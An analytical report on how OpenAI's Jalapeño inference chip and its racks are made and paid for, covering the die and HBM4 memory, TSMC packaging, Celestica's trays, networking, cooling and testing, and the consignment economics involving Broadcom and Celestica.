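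Harvesting works a little differently for OpenAI than for a company that sells chips. Nvidia or AMD can sell a weaker die as a cheaper product. OpenAI would rather have identical chips, because the slowest chip often limits the speed of all the chips running the same model together. The usual solution is to set the specification below what a perfect die could do. Nvidia's H100 die, for example, has 144 processor blocks, but the main version of the chip uses only 132. Tom's Hardware reports that Jalapeño has 64 core slices, but it is not clear whether that is every slice on the die or whether the die also has spares.

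Jalapeño's yield is not public either, and it could be higher or lower than this model's estimate. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched than a random spread would, but some dies without defects are still too slow or use too much power.

### The memory stacks

HBM4 is the latest generation of high-bandwidth memory in production. Each stack consists of thin memory dies piled on a base die and connected by vertical wires through the silicon. The base die handles traffic between the stack and the processor. A stack is fast because its connection is very wide. HBM4 has 2,048 data pins per stack, twice as many as the previous generation, and the speed in the official standard is up to 8 gigabits per second per pin, according to Business Wire.

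Shan and colleagues write that Jalapeño's memory runs at 10 gigabits per second per pin. From this, one can calculate the number of stacks:

- 2,048 pins × 10 gigabits per second = 20,480 gigabits per second
- 20,480 ÷ 8 bits per byte = 2,560 gigabytes per second, or 2.56 terabytes per second per stack
- 15.4 ÷ 2.56 = 6.02 stacks

Six stacks would provide 15.36 terabytes per second, which rounds to the 15.4 on OpenAI's slide. The match is weaker evidence for six stacks than it looks, because Shan and colleagues seem to have calculated the pin speed from the total bandwidth, which required assuming a number of stacks.

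The capacity is a better check because it doesn't depend on the pin speed. If six stacks hold 216 GiB, each holds 36 GiB. (A GiB is 2³⁰ bytes, about 7% more than a billion, though memory makers usually write GB for both.) That is a standard size, since Samsung (2026) offers 12-layer HBM4 stacks of 24 to 36 GB. Nine stacks of 24 would also add up to 216, but their pins would have to run at only 6.7 gigabits per second to give the published bandwidth. This is below the standard speed for HBM4, and a buyer would be unlikely to pay for nine stacks and then run them that slowly.

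TechRadar reports six stacks, as does TrendForce's *OpenAI Debuts Jalapeño AI Inference Chip, with Samsung Reportedly Supplying HBM4* (2026), which took the number from Tom's Hardware. ServeTheHome's account of the Hot Chips slides doesn't give a stack count, but its figures are consistent with six.

The compute die's 64 core slices are also consistent with six HBM4 stacks. Each stack has 32 independent channels, so six stacks have 192, or exactly three per slice. Each slice would then have about 3.4 GiB of memory and 240 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. OpenAI has not published this mapping, but an even division would make it simple to give every slice its own nearby memory.

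It also makes channel harvesting harder to understand. The published capacity and bandwidth are those of six complete stacks, with no spare channels. If OpenAI switches off a faulty channel, that chip should lose about 1.1 GiB of memory and 80 gigabytes per second of bandwidth. OpenAI may accept some chips slightly below specification, or Shan and colleagues may mean channels inside the compute die.

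Jalapeño's memory speed of 10 gigabits per second is high for HBM4 but not extreme. Shan and colleagues give 9.6 for Nvidia's Rubin, and Samsung advertises a steady 11.7 for its stacks and up to 13. If Jalapeño uses Samsung's stacks, it runs them about 15% below their normal speed, which should save power and leave some margin for weaker parts.

### Who makes the memory

Samsung is the likely memory supplier. In March 2026 the Korea Economic Daily, citing unnamed industry sources, reported that Samsung would supply up to 800 million gigabits of 12-layer HBM4 for OpenAI's first processor in the second half of the year. Samsung declined to comment (Yang, 2026, *Samsung to Supply HBM4 Chips for OpenAI's Custom Processor Project*).

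A day later, TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Allocates 50%+ of Pyeongtaek Foundry Capacity to HBM4 Base Die* (2026) added that Samsung would be the only supplier and OpenAI its third-largest HBM4 customer that year, after Nvidia and AMD. The article called the chip Titan, a name used before the June launch, but described it as a first-generation chip made with Broadcom at TSMC, which fits Jalapeño. The two accounts are not independent, because TrendForce cited the same newspaper under its Korean name, Hankyung.

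Later reports support this but don't confirm it. According to TrendForce's *OpenAI Says It Is Working with Samsung on Next-Gen Chips* (2026), Harrison Kim, the head of OpenAI's Korean business, said in September that OpenAI and Samsung had made significant progress on producing and researching OpenAI's next chips, but he did not specify Samsung's role. The memory specifications don't identify the supplier either, because SK Hynix and Micron have also developed 36 GB stacks that reach 10 gigabits per second.

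The 800 million gigabits of memory in the March report would fill about 2.8 million 36 GB stacks (288 gigabits each), enough for 463,000 Jalapeño chips. At 45 usable dies per wafer, TSMC would have to process more than 10,000 wafers to make that many compute dies. The newspaper's figure was an upper limit, though, and OpenAI may not have taken that much memory.

If Samsung does supply the memory, each package will also contain logic silicon from one of TSMC's rivals. Samsung's memory division largely made both the memory dies and the base die for earlier generations, but the HBM4 base die is complicated enough that Samsung makes it on its foundry's 4-nanometer process. TrendForce reported in March that Samsung planned to use more than half of its foundry capacity of 30,000 wafers per month at Pyeongtaek for these base dies.

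### Joining the parts

CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is also the order of assembly. The method is needed because the compute die and the memory require far more connections than an ordinary circuit board can provide. Six memory stacks have 12,288 data pins in total, and their wires must reach the compute die within a few millimeters.

TSMC therefore mounts the dies on an interposer, a thin layer with wiring almost as fine as a chip's own. It starts with a wafer-sized sheet of interposers. Machines place the compute die, I/O die and memory stacks on each interposer and bond them through thousands of microscopic solder bumps. They fill the gaps beneath the dies with resin so that the bumps don't crack when the parts heat up and expand at different rates. They also enclose the group in a molding compound.

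Next, TSMC thins the back of the sheet until its vertical connections are exposed, adds larger solder bumps there and cuts the sheet into separate modules. Each module goes onto a substrate, a small multilayer board that spreads the connections far enough apart for a server's circuit board. A metal lid or stiffening frame usually goes on last to keep the package flat and help the cooling system remove heat.

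The interposer has to be larger than the area a scanner can print in one exposure. A memory stack covers a little more than 100 square millimeters, so the compute die and six stacks need about 1,500 square millimeters, or nearly two full exposure fields, before counting the I/O die. TSMC can make the interposer by joining several exposures on one piece of silicon, or by setting small silicon bridges into a larger layer of other material. It sells CoWoS in both forms, and OpenAI has not said which Jalapeño uses.

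Jalapeño's package is fairly simple by current standards. TSMC plans to produce interposers of 14 reticle fields in 2028, with room for about ten large compute dies and 20 memory stacks, according to chippub. Futurum Group credits Broadcom with a decade of experience in advanced packaging, much of it from Google's TPUs. Broadcom's most advanced method stacks compute dies face to face and can combine more than 6,000 square millimeters of silicon with up to 12 memory stacks. Production shipments of chips made this way began only in February 2026. Jalapeño has a single compute die, so it can avoid this stacking and its risks.

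Even a simple package can fail in many places. If TSMC attaches eight parts (the two logic dies and six memory stacks) and each attachment succeeds 99% of the time, only 92% of the packages will work. One bad joint can ruin an entire package, including memory that worked before assembly, so manufacturers test every die and memory stack first. A fault that the wafer test missed costs much more than one die once the package is assembled.

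Neither TSMC nor OpenAI has said where each step takes place. TSMC has long concentrated its 3-nanometer production at Fab 18 in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, so the two logic dies probably come from there. The packaging location is less certain because TSMC runs CoWoS lines at several sites in Taiwan and sometimes hires outside companies for later steps, such as mounting modules on substrates.

The final test is the first to run the whole package as one device. The tester sends data to and from the memory at full speed, runs the compute die near its rated power, and checks the high-speed links. It may also hold the package at a high temperature and voltage for hours, because parts with hidden weaknesses tend to fail early. Only packages that pass go on to board assembly.

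Production qualification, which OpenAI was still carrying out in August, puts fewer chips through harsher tests. Engineers typically heat and cool some samples hundreds of times and run others under stress for weeks to see whether the solder joints, memory and silicon will last for years in a data center. If a sample fails, they may change the materials, the assembly process or the chip itself, then test again.

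## How Celestica builds the boards and racks

To run a model, a Jalapeño package that has passed its final test still needs a board that supplies current at less than one volt, cooling, a host computer, and fast links to the other chips running the same model. Celestica builds the equipment that provides these.

### A manufacturer that also designs

Celestica is a large contract manufacturer, a company that builds electronics for other companies to sell or use. Its revenue was $5.83 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *Celestica expects revenue to almost double to $40 billion in 2027* (2026).

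Some contract manufacturers only build what the customer has designed. The customer supplies finished drawings and a parts list, and the manufacturer buys the parts, assembles them and checks the result against the drawings. If a connector is hard for a worker to reach, the customer's engineers have to change the drawings. A manufacturer that also designs can fix such problems before anyone orders parts. However, this makes the customer somewhat dependent on that manufacturer, because it is harder to move a product to another factory when the first one designed part of it.

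Celestica designs hardware as well as manufacturing it. On its July earnings call, Celestica (2026) told investors that it had been investing in its design organization for over a decade and would have close to 2,000 design engineers by the end of the year. Much of the design in most of its network switches is its own. It did not say how much of the Jalapeño system is its own design.

The companies' descriptions suggest a joint effort. Celestica called itself a "strategic systems partner" to OpenAI and Broadcom, and OpenAI credited it with "board, rack, and system expertise". Shan and colleagues write that OpenAI did the system-level design in partnership with Celestica. It is unclear from these descriptions which company's engineers designed which board. Celestica's part was probably largest in the switch trays, since switches are its specialty. It also designs and makes the switch that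 links the accelerators in Helios, a competing AI rack, under a collaboration that AMD (2026) announced in March.

### Two racks and 40 trays

A Jalapeño system has two racks. One holds the host computers, and the other holds the accelerators and the switches that connect them. The equipment sits in flat trays that slide into the racks like drawers. Shan and colleagues report that the engineers named the trays after curry dishes.

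| Tray | Rack | Number | What each tray holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katsu | Host | 16 | Two AMD EPYC processors, 1.5 terabytes of memory, network connections totaling 400 gigabits per second |
| Vindaloo | Accelerator | 16 | Eight Jalapeño chips |
| Chana (local) | Accelerator | 6 | One Tomahawk 6 switch chip |
| Chana (global) | Accelerator | 2 | Probably two Tomahawk 6 switch chips |

The Katsu trays are fairly ordinary servers. In a system like this, the host processors run the operating system, receive prompts from the data center's network, load the model's weights and start programs on the accelerators. Each Katsu tray connects to the Vindaloo tray next to it through eight copper PCIe cables, which run horizontally across the front of the racks. That makes 128 cables in total, presumably one per chip.

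The host processors belong to AMD's "Turin" generation. Roach (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts* that OpenAI's hardware chief called the choice "pragmatic" and thought Nvidia's standalone Vera processor was less mature. A new accelerator has unknown faults, and engineers can find them faster if they already trust the host computer.

OpenAI has not explained why it put the hosts in a separate rack. The separation lets technicians repair or replace a host without pulling out eight accelerators, and OpenAI could switch to a newer processor without redesigning the Vindaloo tray. The arrangement takes more floor space and cables, but OpenAI is short of electricity rather than floor space.

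The accelerator rack draws about 130 kilowatts. The host rack draws about 31 kilowatts in use, but the data center has to provide 50. The usual figure of 160 kilowatts for the whole system is therefore an estimate of what it consumes. A site that reserves power for the worst case would need 180 kilowatts.

The 128 chips, rated at 700 watts each, account for 89.6 of the accelerator rack's 130 kilowatts. The other 40 kilowatts or so go to the switches, the optical parts, the memory and controllers on the boards, and losses in voltage conversion. In OpenAI's tests, each chip stayed at or below 550 watts, which would bring their share down to about 70 kilowatts and leave the rack well under its limit.

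### The network inside the rack

Chips that share a large model exchange intermediate results many times for each token. The links that carry these results are called a scale-up network because they let a group of accelerators work almost like one larger machine.

According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI confirmed at Hot Chips that Jalapeño's scale-up network uses Ethernet, the family of standards used in ordinary office and data center networks. The switches use Tomahawk 6, a Broadcom chip that can pass 102.4 terabits per second between its ports.

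With 24 lanes per chip for traffic within the rack, the totals are:

- 24 lanes × 200 gigabits per second = 4.8 terabits per second per chip
- 128 chips × 4.8 terabits per second = 614.4 terabits per second
- 6 switch chips × 102.4 terabits per second = 614.4 terabits per second

Six Tomahawk 6 switch chips have exactly the capacity that 128 accelerators need. Each accelerator sends four lanes to each of the six switches, so each switch receives 128 × 4 = 512 lanes, its maximum. Any accelerator in the rack can reach any other through a single switch, and all of them can send at full speed at once if the traffic is spread evenly.

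Four lanes together carry 800 gigabits per second, which may be why Shan and colleagues describe the chip's lanes as "800G". If each lane ran at that speed, the network would be four times faster than the totals they give elsewhere in the article. The 4.8 terabits per second equals the 600 gigabytes per second on OpenAI's slide.

Spreading each chip's lanes over six switches also keeps all the chips connected to one another if one switch fails. Each chip would lose a sixth of its bandwidth, or 100 gigabytes per second, and software would have to detect the failure and reroute the data. If each switch instead served a fixed group of chips, one failure could cut off about 21 of them.

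But with all 512 lanes in use, the six switches have no ports left for connections outside the rack, so OpenAI needed a second set of switches to link the racks.

### Linking 16 racks

The second network joins up to 16 accelerator racks, or 2,048 chips. Each chip's other eight lanes connect it to this network and carry 1.6 terabits (200 gigabytes) per second, a third of its bandwidth within the rack.

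The two kinds of connection suit different ways of splitting a model across chips. In tensor parallelism, several chips share each large multiplication and must combine their results before the next step starts. This takes a lot of bandwidth, so OpenAI keeps it on the faster local network. Expert parallelism is for models that contain many subnetworks, or "experts", and use only a few of them for each token. Different chips hold different experts, and the network carries each token's data to the chips holding the experts selected for it. According to ServeTheHome, OpenAI assigned this traffic to the lower-bandwidth connections.

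Data for another rack first travels over copper to one of the two global Chana trays. Shan and colleagues think that each of these trays holds two Tomahawk 6 chips, for 204.8 terabits per second in total. The arithmetic supports them:

- 128 chips × 0.8 terabits per second = 102.4 terabits per second arriving from the rack's own accelerators
- The same amount again has to leave for other racks
- 102.4 + 102.4 = 204.8 terabits per second

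One switch chip would have enough capacity for the accelerators but none left for the outgoing links. OpenAI could have managed with fewer outgoing links, but then the accelerators could not all have used their full 1.6 terabits per second.

At the front of the tray, transceivers turn the electrical signals into light, because copper can carry such fast signals a few meters at most. Each transceiver handles 1.6 terabits per second, so a tray needs 64 of them and a rack needs 128, or one for every accelerator. A full group of 16 racks would need 2,048.

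Shan and colleagues think the light then passes through an optical circuit switch in each rack. The switch connects one fiber to another, often by tilting tiny mirrors, and leaves the connection in place until an operator or a control program changes it. Unlike a Tomahawk chip, it does not convert the light to electricity or read the addresses on the data. It uses little power and adds almost no delay, but changing a connection takes far longer than sending a piece of data, so it can't direct each message separately. Its main use would be to choose which racks belong to a group and to replace a broken rack with a working one without moving cables.

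They also describe the larger network as "rail-only", with eight rails. In AI clusters, a rail usually connects the chips that have the same position in every tray. If OpenAI follows this pattern, the first chip in each Vindaloo tray belongs to the first rail, the second to the second, and so on, which would put 256 chips on each rail. To reach a chip on a different rail in another rack, data would first cross the local network to a neighboring chip on the destination rail. This adds a step for some traffic but avoids a layer of switches. A rack's 128 transceivers would divide into 16 per rail, enough for a direct link to each of the other 15 racks with one left over.

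OpenAI calls the design a "half-flattened" two-level Clos network. A Clos network connects many switches in levels so that there are several routes between any two points. In the usual two-level version, data goes up from a lower switch to an upper one and back down. The published accounts of the talk do not define "half-flattened", but it could mean that OpenAI replaced the upper level of Tomahawk switches with fibers and optical circuit switches.

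The reason OpenAI needs 2,048 chips in one network is less obvious. Shan and colleagues suggest future models with 10 to 20 trillion parameters, or conversations of 2 to 4 million tokens. At four bits each, 20 trillion parameters would take up only 10 terabytes of the almost 30 in one accelerator rack. The larger network is more useful for storing the data a model keeps for each conversation (the KV cache), which grows with the conversation's length and the number of users. It also allows experts to be spread over more chips, so that each chip has fewer weights to read. Shan and colleagues estimate that the scale-up network accounts for only about 10% of the system's cost, so OpenAI can afford to build a larger one than it needs at first.

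The evidence for these details varies:

| Detail | Basis |
|---|---|
| Separate host and accelerator racks | OpenAI's talk, in ServeTheHome |
| Groups of 128 and 2,048 chips, at 600 and 200 gigabytes per second per chip | OpenAI's talk, in ServeTheHome |
| Ethernet, Tomahawk 6 and 200-gigabit links | OpenAI's talk and answers to questions, in Tom's Hardware |
| AMD host processors | Shan and colleagues; OpenAI's hardware chief, in Roach |
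| Tray names and numbers, copper backplane, rack power | Shan and colleagues, stated as fact |
| Two switch chips in each global tray | Shan and colleagues, as a guess that the arithmetic supports |
| Optical circuit switches | Shan and colleagues, as a guess |

### From bare board to finished tray

Celestica has not published a step-by-step account of how it builds these racks, but the order of work is much the same for any AI server.

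Board design comes first. On a Vindaloo board, eight packages each have 32 high-speed lanes that leave through the back of the tray. Each lane needs one pair of wires to send and another to receive, so the designers must fit 8 × 32 × 2 = 512 pairs. The two wires in a pair carry opposite versions of the same signal, and the receiver measures the difference between them, which cancels most interference.

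At 200 gigabits per second, small layout errors matter. Links this fast normally send two bits at a time by using four voltage levels, and each level lasts about 10 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). A signal travels only about two millimeters in that time. If one wire in a pair is half a millimeter longer than the other, the signals on the two wires arrive about a quarter of a level's duration apart. The designers therefore match the lengths closely and choose board materials that absorb little of the signal. They also have the board maker drill out unused sections of the plated holes that connect the layers, because those sections would reflect part of the signal.

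Supplying power is the other main difficulty. A chip that drew all of its 700 watts at 0.8 volts would need 875 amps, more than four times the supply of a typical American house. Heat losses in a conductor grow with the square of the current, so engineers bring power to the board at a higher voltage and put converters as close to each package as they can. The converters leave less room for the high-speed wiring.

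Next, machines apply solder paste to the bare board through a stencil and set thousands of small parts on it. The board then travels through an oven that melts the solder. The accelerator package is the hardest part to attach because it is large and bends slightly in the heat. Some joints stay open if a corner lifts, and neighboring drops of solder can merge if it sinks. Factories inspect the joints with X-rays because they are hidden underneath the package.

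Technicians can sometimes reheat a badly attached package, remove it and try again, but each attempt stresses the chip and the board. Because the package is worth far more than the board, manufacturers try to find wiring faults in the board before attaching the package.

After mounting, a test machine checks for broken connections and wrong components. Workers then put the board into its metal tray, fit the cooling hardware, connect the management controller that monitors temperatures and voltages, and load the first software. The tray then goes through its own test with the power on. Replacing a faulty converter at this stage is much cheaper than replacing it after the tray has been installed in a rack with 39 others.

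### Assembling and cabling the racks

Rack integration starts with an empty frame. Workers install the power supplies and the busbar, a thick metal conductor that runs up the back of the rack and feeds every tray. Many AI racks distribute power at around 50 volts. At that voltage, Jalapeño's 130 kilowatts would require 2,600 amps. Nvidia designed a busbar for nearly twice that, 5,000 amps, for its Vera Rubin NVL144 rack, according to Electronic Design's *Taking the Data Center to the Next Level*.

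The backplane goes in next, at the back of the rack. It consists of copper cables, as in Nvidia's current racks. Cables replaced the large circuit board usually used in older equipment because a good cable weakens the signal less than the same length of board. The cables are passive, which means they contain no electronics and use no power. When a worker pushes in a tray, it connects to all the cables at once.

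The number of wires is large. Each chip has 48 pairs to the local switches and 16 to the global ones, or 64 in total:

- Local: 128 chips × 48 pairs = 6,144 pairs
- Global: 128 chips × 16 pairs = 2,048 pairs
- Total: 8,192 pairs, or 16,384 signal wires

Manufacturers usually make such cables in preassembled blocks, test each block and bolt it into the frame, so workers do not connect the cables one by one. But every pair of wires still passes through a connector at each end, and dirt, a bent contact or a slightly crooked tray can spoil the signal.

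Even a low failure rate adds up over so many connections. If each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being faulty, a rack will have 0.8 faulty pairs on average, and only 44% of racks will have none. At 1 in 100,000, the share with none rises to 92%. These rates are illustrative, since neither OpenAI nor Celestica has published real ones, and the system can probably work around some failures. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI invested in redundancy at the tray level, but do not say what form it takes.

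A bad pair can also be hard to find because the fault may lie in the chip's package, a solder joint, the board, either connector, the cable or the switch. Technicians often find it by swapping trays to see whether the problem moves, but each swap wears the contacts further.

The rest of the cables attach at the front, including the 128 PCIe cables between the racks, the fibers from the transceivers, and the host trays' connections to the data center's network. Together they can block a technician's access to the trays, so the designers have to route them as carefully as the wires on the boards.

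### How the racks are probably cooled

The accelerator rack is very likely liquid-cooled, given the power figures, but neither OpenAI's announcements nor Shan and colleagues describe the cooling.

Nearly all the electricity that a rack uses turns into heat. The flow needed to remove it is:

flow = power ÷ (density × specific heat × temperature rise)

This gives about 7.2 cubic meters of air per second for 130 kilowatts and a rise of 15 degrees Celsius. If the front of the rack is 0.6 meters wide and 2.2 meters high, the air would have to move through the whole front at about 20 kilometers per hour, and faster through the gaps between parts. The fans would be loud and use a lot of scarce power. About 2.1 liters of water per second could carry away the same heat.

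Air can cool a single 700-watt chip, and many data centers use it to cool Nvidia's H100, which has the same power rating. But Nvidia's air-cooled server for eight H100s is about 36 centimeters tall, mostly to make room for large heat sinks and fans. Sixteen of these servers would fill at least three racks. OpenAI fits 16 eight-chip trays and eight switch trays into one rack, which leaves less than about nine centimeters for each tray.

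In the usual liquid design, a metal cold plate with narrow channels sits on each chip. Coolant flows through the plates and out of the tray into a manifold, a vertical pipe that serves the whole rack. The pipes meet the tray at quick-disconnect couplings, which close automatically when a worker pulls the tray out. A heat exchanger transfers the coolant's heat to the building's water without mixing the two liquids.

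At 31 kilowatts, the host rack would need about 1.7 cubic meters of air per second, which good fans can supply. OpenAI could therefore cool it with air and the neighboring rack with liquid, which would be another reason to keep the hosts in a separate rack.

Liquid cooling adds new ways for a rack to fail. If each Vindaloo tray has eight cold plates with two fittings each, the 16 trays contain 256 fittings, not counting the couplings at the back or any plates on the switches. A slow leak can short-circuit a board or corrode it over several months. A blocked channel can make one chip run hot and delay all the chips working with it.

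Nvidia's Vera Rubin tray replaces many separate cables and coolant connections with a shared board and manifold in the middle, which Electronic Design says makes the tray simpler to assemble and more rugged. OpenAI and Celestica have not said whether the Vindaloo tray has a similar design.

### Testing and shipping a full rack

Each tray will have passed its own tests before it reaches the rack, but some faults appear only when the trays work together. A typical rack test begins with the coolant pipes. Technicians fill them with pressurized gas, which won't harm the electronics if it leaks, and watch for a drop in pressure. They then add coolant and turn on the power in stages, while software checks that every tray responds and has the right firmware.

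In the network test, each lane sends a known pattern and the receiver counts the errors. Some errors are normal at these speeds, so Ethernet links send extra data that lets the receiver correct them. On a lane with one error per million bits, the receiver would have to correct 200,000 errors every second, but users wouldn't notice. The tester therefore has to record how many errors are corrected on each lane as well as whether the lane works, because a lane that is close to its limit in the factory may fail after shipping or on a hot day.

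Finally, the chips run at full load, ideally on real models, long enough for every part to reach its working temperature. This test shows whether the power supplies can handle 128 chips starting or stopping a calculation at once. It also reveals chips that give wrong answers without crashing, which a power-on test would miss.

Full-load tests require a factory with the power and cooling of a small data center. If Celestica wanted to ship 50 systems per week and tested each for two days, it would need at least 15 test positions and about 2.4 megawatts of power. If faults doubled the average test time to four days, it would need 29 positions and 4.6 megawatts. Without that added capacity, it would ship only about half as many systems, even with every part in stock.

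Before shipping a rack, workers normally drain the coolant, secure the trays and crate the rack with sensors that record hard knocks. A rack this dense can weigh more than a tonne. The host and accelerator racks probably travel separately, in which case technicians have to reconnect all 128 PCIe cables at the data center. They also need to repeat the link tests, because vibration can loosen a connector that worked in the factory.

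### From a working prototype to repeatable output

By late August 2026, OpenAI had good evidence that the design worked. Shan and colleagues report that within eight days, its engineers went from running a large model on eight chips, which fill one tray, to running it on 32 chips across four trays. This showed that the links between trays could handle a real workload. The test used only a quarter of a rack's 128 chips, and Shan and colleagues do not describe a test on a full rack or on several racks together.

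A prototype can also hide problems that matter in production. Its builders can pick the best chips, replace a suspect cable by hand and adjust the software for that one machine. A factory has to get the same result from ordinary parts, with workers who follow written instructions. If each of the system's 40 trays had a 99% chance of passing the full test the first time, only about 67% of systems would pass without a repair. With a 99.9% chance per tray, about 96% would.

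Hardware companies usually move a new design into production in several rounds. They build a few units to see whether the design works, then more to test its limits, and finally a batch on the production line with the final tools. After each round, engineers trace faults to their causes and change the board, the instructions or the tests. Late changes are expensive because the factory may already have stocked boards and cables that no longer match the design.

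On the July call, Celestica said that its customers place great value on the move from design to volume production, which "is not easy". It added that customers often start a new product with Celestica and later give some of the work to a second manufacturer. In many cases, it said, they have recently asked Celestica to take that work back because Celestica could produce more reliably. Celestica has an interest in telling investors this, but the general point fits Shan and colleagues' view that the remaining hurdles are mostly in hardware.

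The first racks should help find the remaining faults. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reported that Celestica described the racks it would deliver in 2026 as samples, and that OpenAI expected to have only a limited number of systems in place by the end of the year. OpenAI plans to collect reliability data with its data center partners through January 2027. Its next goal is 100 megawatts, or roughly 600 systems with about five million pairs of copper wires in their backplanes. If the early racks reveal a weak connector or a fitting that leaks after a few months, Celestica will have to correct it while preparing to build hundreds more.

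## Who orders, who pays and which parts are scarce

Some parts of a Jalapeño rack have to be ordered more than a year before the rack ships, so OpenAI and its suppliers must commit money long before the system is in use. Most of that money probably goes through Broadcom. Celestica builds the finished machine but is likely to handle only a small part of the money paid for it.

### Who orders from whom

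OpenAI decides how many systems it wants. Broadcom then probably orders the wafers and packaging from TSMC, since it reportedly helped OpenAI secure capacity there in 2024.

It is less clear who buys the high-bandwidth memory (HBM4). Tan named Samsung and SK Hynix as Broadcom's suppliers, while the Korean reports described OpenAI as Samsung's customer. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI negotiates the volume and Broadcom places the orders. Either way, the memory has to reach the packaging line before TSMC can finish a chip.

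On its July 2026 earnings call, Celestica identified OpenAI as the "digital native customer" for its custom racks. This suggests that OpenAI, not Broadcom, is buying the racks from Celestica. However, OpenAI announced in October 2025 that Broadcom would deploy the racks, and the three companies have not published their contracts.

### What consignment leaves out of Celestica's revenue

In a turnkey program, a contract manufacturer buys all the parts for a product and charges the customer for the finished item. In a consigned program, the customer buys some of the expensive parts and sends them to the factory. The manufacturer installs these parts but never owns them, so their price does not appear in its revenue or costs.

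When an analyst asked on the July call which method would apply to OpenAI, Celestica said it was fair to assume "the dynamics of a consigned program" for now, with material costs staying out of its revenue. It added that its revenue from most compute products already excludes the silicon. Its revenue from most network switches does include the silicon.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the accelerators in one system cost $4 million, the other parts cost $600,000, and Celestica charges $200,000 for its work, of which $60,000 is profit.

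| | Celestica buys everything | Customer supplies the accelerators | Customer supplies all parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celestica's revenue per system | $4.8 million | $0.8 million | $0.2 million |
| Revenue from 4,000 systems | $19.2 billion | $3.2 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 1.3% | 7.5% | 30% |

The factory does the same work and earns the same profit in all three cases. If OpenAI supplies the accelerators, $3.2 billion in Celestica revenue represents systems worth $19.2 billion.

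Celestica called the OpenAI racks an opportunity worth "several billion" dollars in 2027. The systems would therefore be worth much more, but we can't tell from the forecast how many there will be. At the invented prices, $3.2 billion would correspond to 4,000 systems if OpenAI supplied only the accelerators, and 16,000 if it supplied every part.

The first of these is more likely, because it matches how Celestica describes its other compute products. The switches make the estimate harder, because each Jalapeño system probably has ten of Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 switch chips, and Celestica did not say whether OpenAI would supply those too.

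Consignment also determines who pays for parts while they wait in the factory. If Celestica built 50 systems per week and kept a four-week stock of accelerators, those chips would cost $800 million at the example's prices. Celestica had $536 million in cash at the end of June. Under consignment, OpenAI or its lenders would have to provide the money for that stock.

In return, OpenAI can negotiate directly for the most expensive parts, and it doesn't pay Celestica a markup on them. But it takes on more of the risk. If a redesign makes the chips obsolete before Celestica can install them, OpenAI, as their owner, bears most of the loss.

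### Ordering parts a year ahead

Celestica said in July that lead times for some products were "well above 52 weeks". A part with a 52-week lead time must be ordered by September 2026 to go into a rack in September 2027. The revised B0 version of Jalapeño was still being manufactured in September 2026, so anyone ordering such parts for B0 racks by then had to do so before testing the chip.

Celestica protects itself by making customers commit early. Some have given it binding forecasts that cover 12 to 18 months, which would run to between July 2027 and January 2028 if counted from late July 2026. Customers have also placed non-cancelable, non-refundable orders for silicon with long lead times. Celestica did not say which of these terms apply to OpenAI.

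These commitments make a delay in any single part expensive. If the accelerators arrive three months late, the boards and switch chips may still arrive on time, and someone has to pay for them and store them. The manufacturer can't easily use a board designed for Jalapeño in another product.

Binding orders also make demand easier to judge. When demand began to rise earlier in 2026, customers' requests changed constantly, which Celestica compared to throwing spaghetti at a wall to see what would stick. The requests settled down once suppliers had worked out how much they could produce. In a shortage, buyers have a reason to ask for more than they need, so a forecast backed by money is much better evidence of demand than one without.

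Celestica asks customers to contribute to specialized equipment and one-time costs, and pays most of the rest itself. It told investors that it does not finance customers' purchases and that it checks whether they have the credit to support their commitments.

The long wait for parts also makes it harder for OpenAI to change manufacturers. Celestica said it can take on extra work quickly when the materials are already on their way, because it doesn't have to "get back in line". A new manufacturer might have to go to the back of the line unless OpenAI could transfer the parts orders to it.

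### Celestica's finances and factories

Celestica expects $21 billion of revenue in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to Evertiq's summary of the company's third-quarter report. OpenAI accounts for several billion dollars of the 2027 total. Most of the $19 billion increase must come from other sources, including faster network switches, other companies' AI servers and AMD's Helios racks, which Celestica also values at several billion dollars.

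Celestica has raised its outlook more than once. In July, it expected $20.5 billion in 2026 and said only that growth in 2027 would exceed 65%. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Celestica says awarded programs already put 2028 demand above its 2027 outlook* that customers' forecasts for 2028 are "meaningfully higher" than the 2027 outlook, counting only work Celestica has already won. Celestica did not say how much of the 2028 demand is binding.

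To prepare, Celestica increased its spending on buildings and equipment from 1.1% of revenue in the second quarter of 2025 to 5.6% a year later. It plans to spend about $1 billion in 2026 and $1.5 billion to $2 billion in 2027. It also raised $3.45 billion by selling shares in the third quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Celestica Q3 2026* (2026), which cites the company's SEC filing. That is more than the high end of its planned spending for the two years combined.

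Celestica is spending some of the money in Thailand, one of its main manufacturing locations. In Texas, it is investing in Richardson and has begun to open new capacity in Fort Worth, with more to follow in 2027. It is also moving some switch production to Japan at customers' request. Celestica said customers want about as much growth in the United States as in Asia, but it did not name the plants that will build OpenAI's racks.

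Celestica said its constraint was materials, and that it had enough factory capacity for 2026 and plans in place for 2027. It had set its revenue forecast below demand to allow for parts shortages.

A bigger risk for Celestica is how much it depends on a few customers. Its three largest provided 63% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, up from 59% in the third quarter of 2025 (Celestica, 2025). Business from OpenAI could make Celestica less dependent on those three, but OpenAI still has to borrow heavily to buy hardware.

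### Broadcom's revenue and margins

Broadcom had revenue of $29.59 billion in its fiscal third quarter, up 86% from a year earlier, according to SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom beats expectations as AI labs double down on custom chips* (2026). Broadcom had expected $16 billion of that quarter's revenue to come from AI semiconductors, which include custom accelerators and networking chips.

Broadcom expects AI chips to bring in more than $100 billion in 2027. Anthropic will reportedly account for over 40% of that (Deutscher, 2026, *Broadcom reportedly seeking up to $100B in debt financing*). If the total were $100 billion and Anthropic's share 40%, Google, OpenAI and all other customers would account for the remaining $60 billion, so OpenAI is unlikely to be Broadcom's largest AI customer that year. This could matter if Broadcom has to divide scarce parts among its customers.

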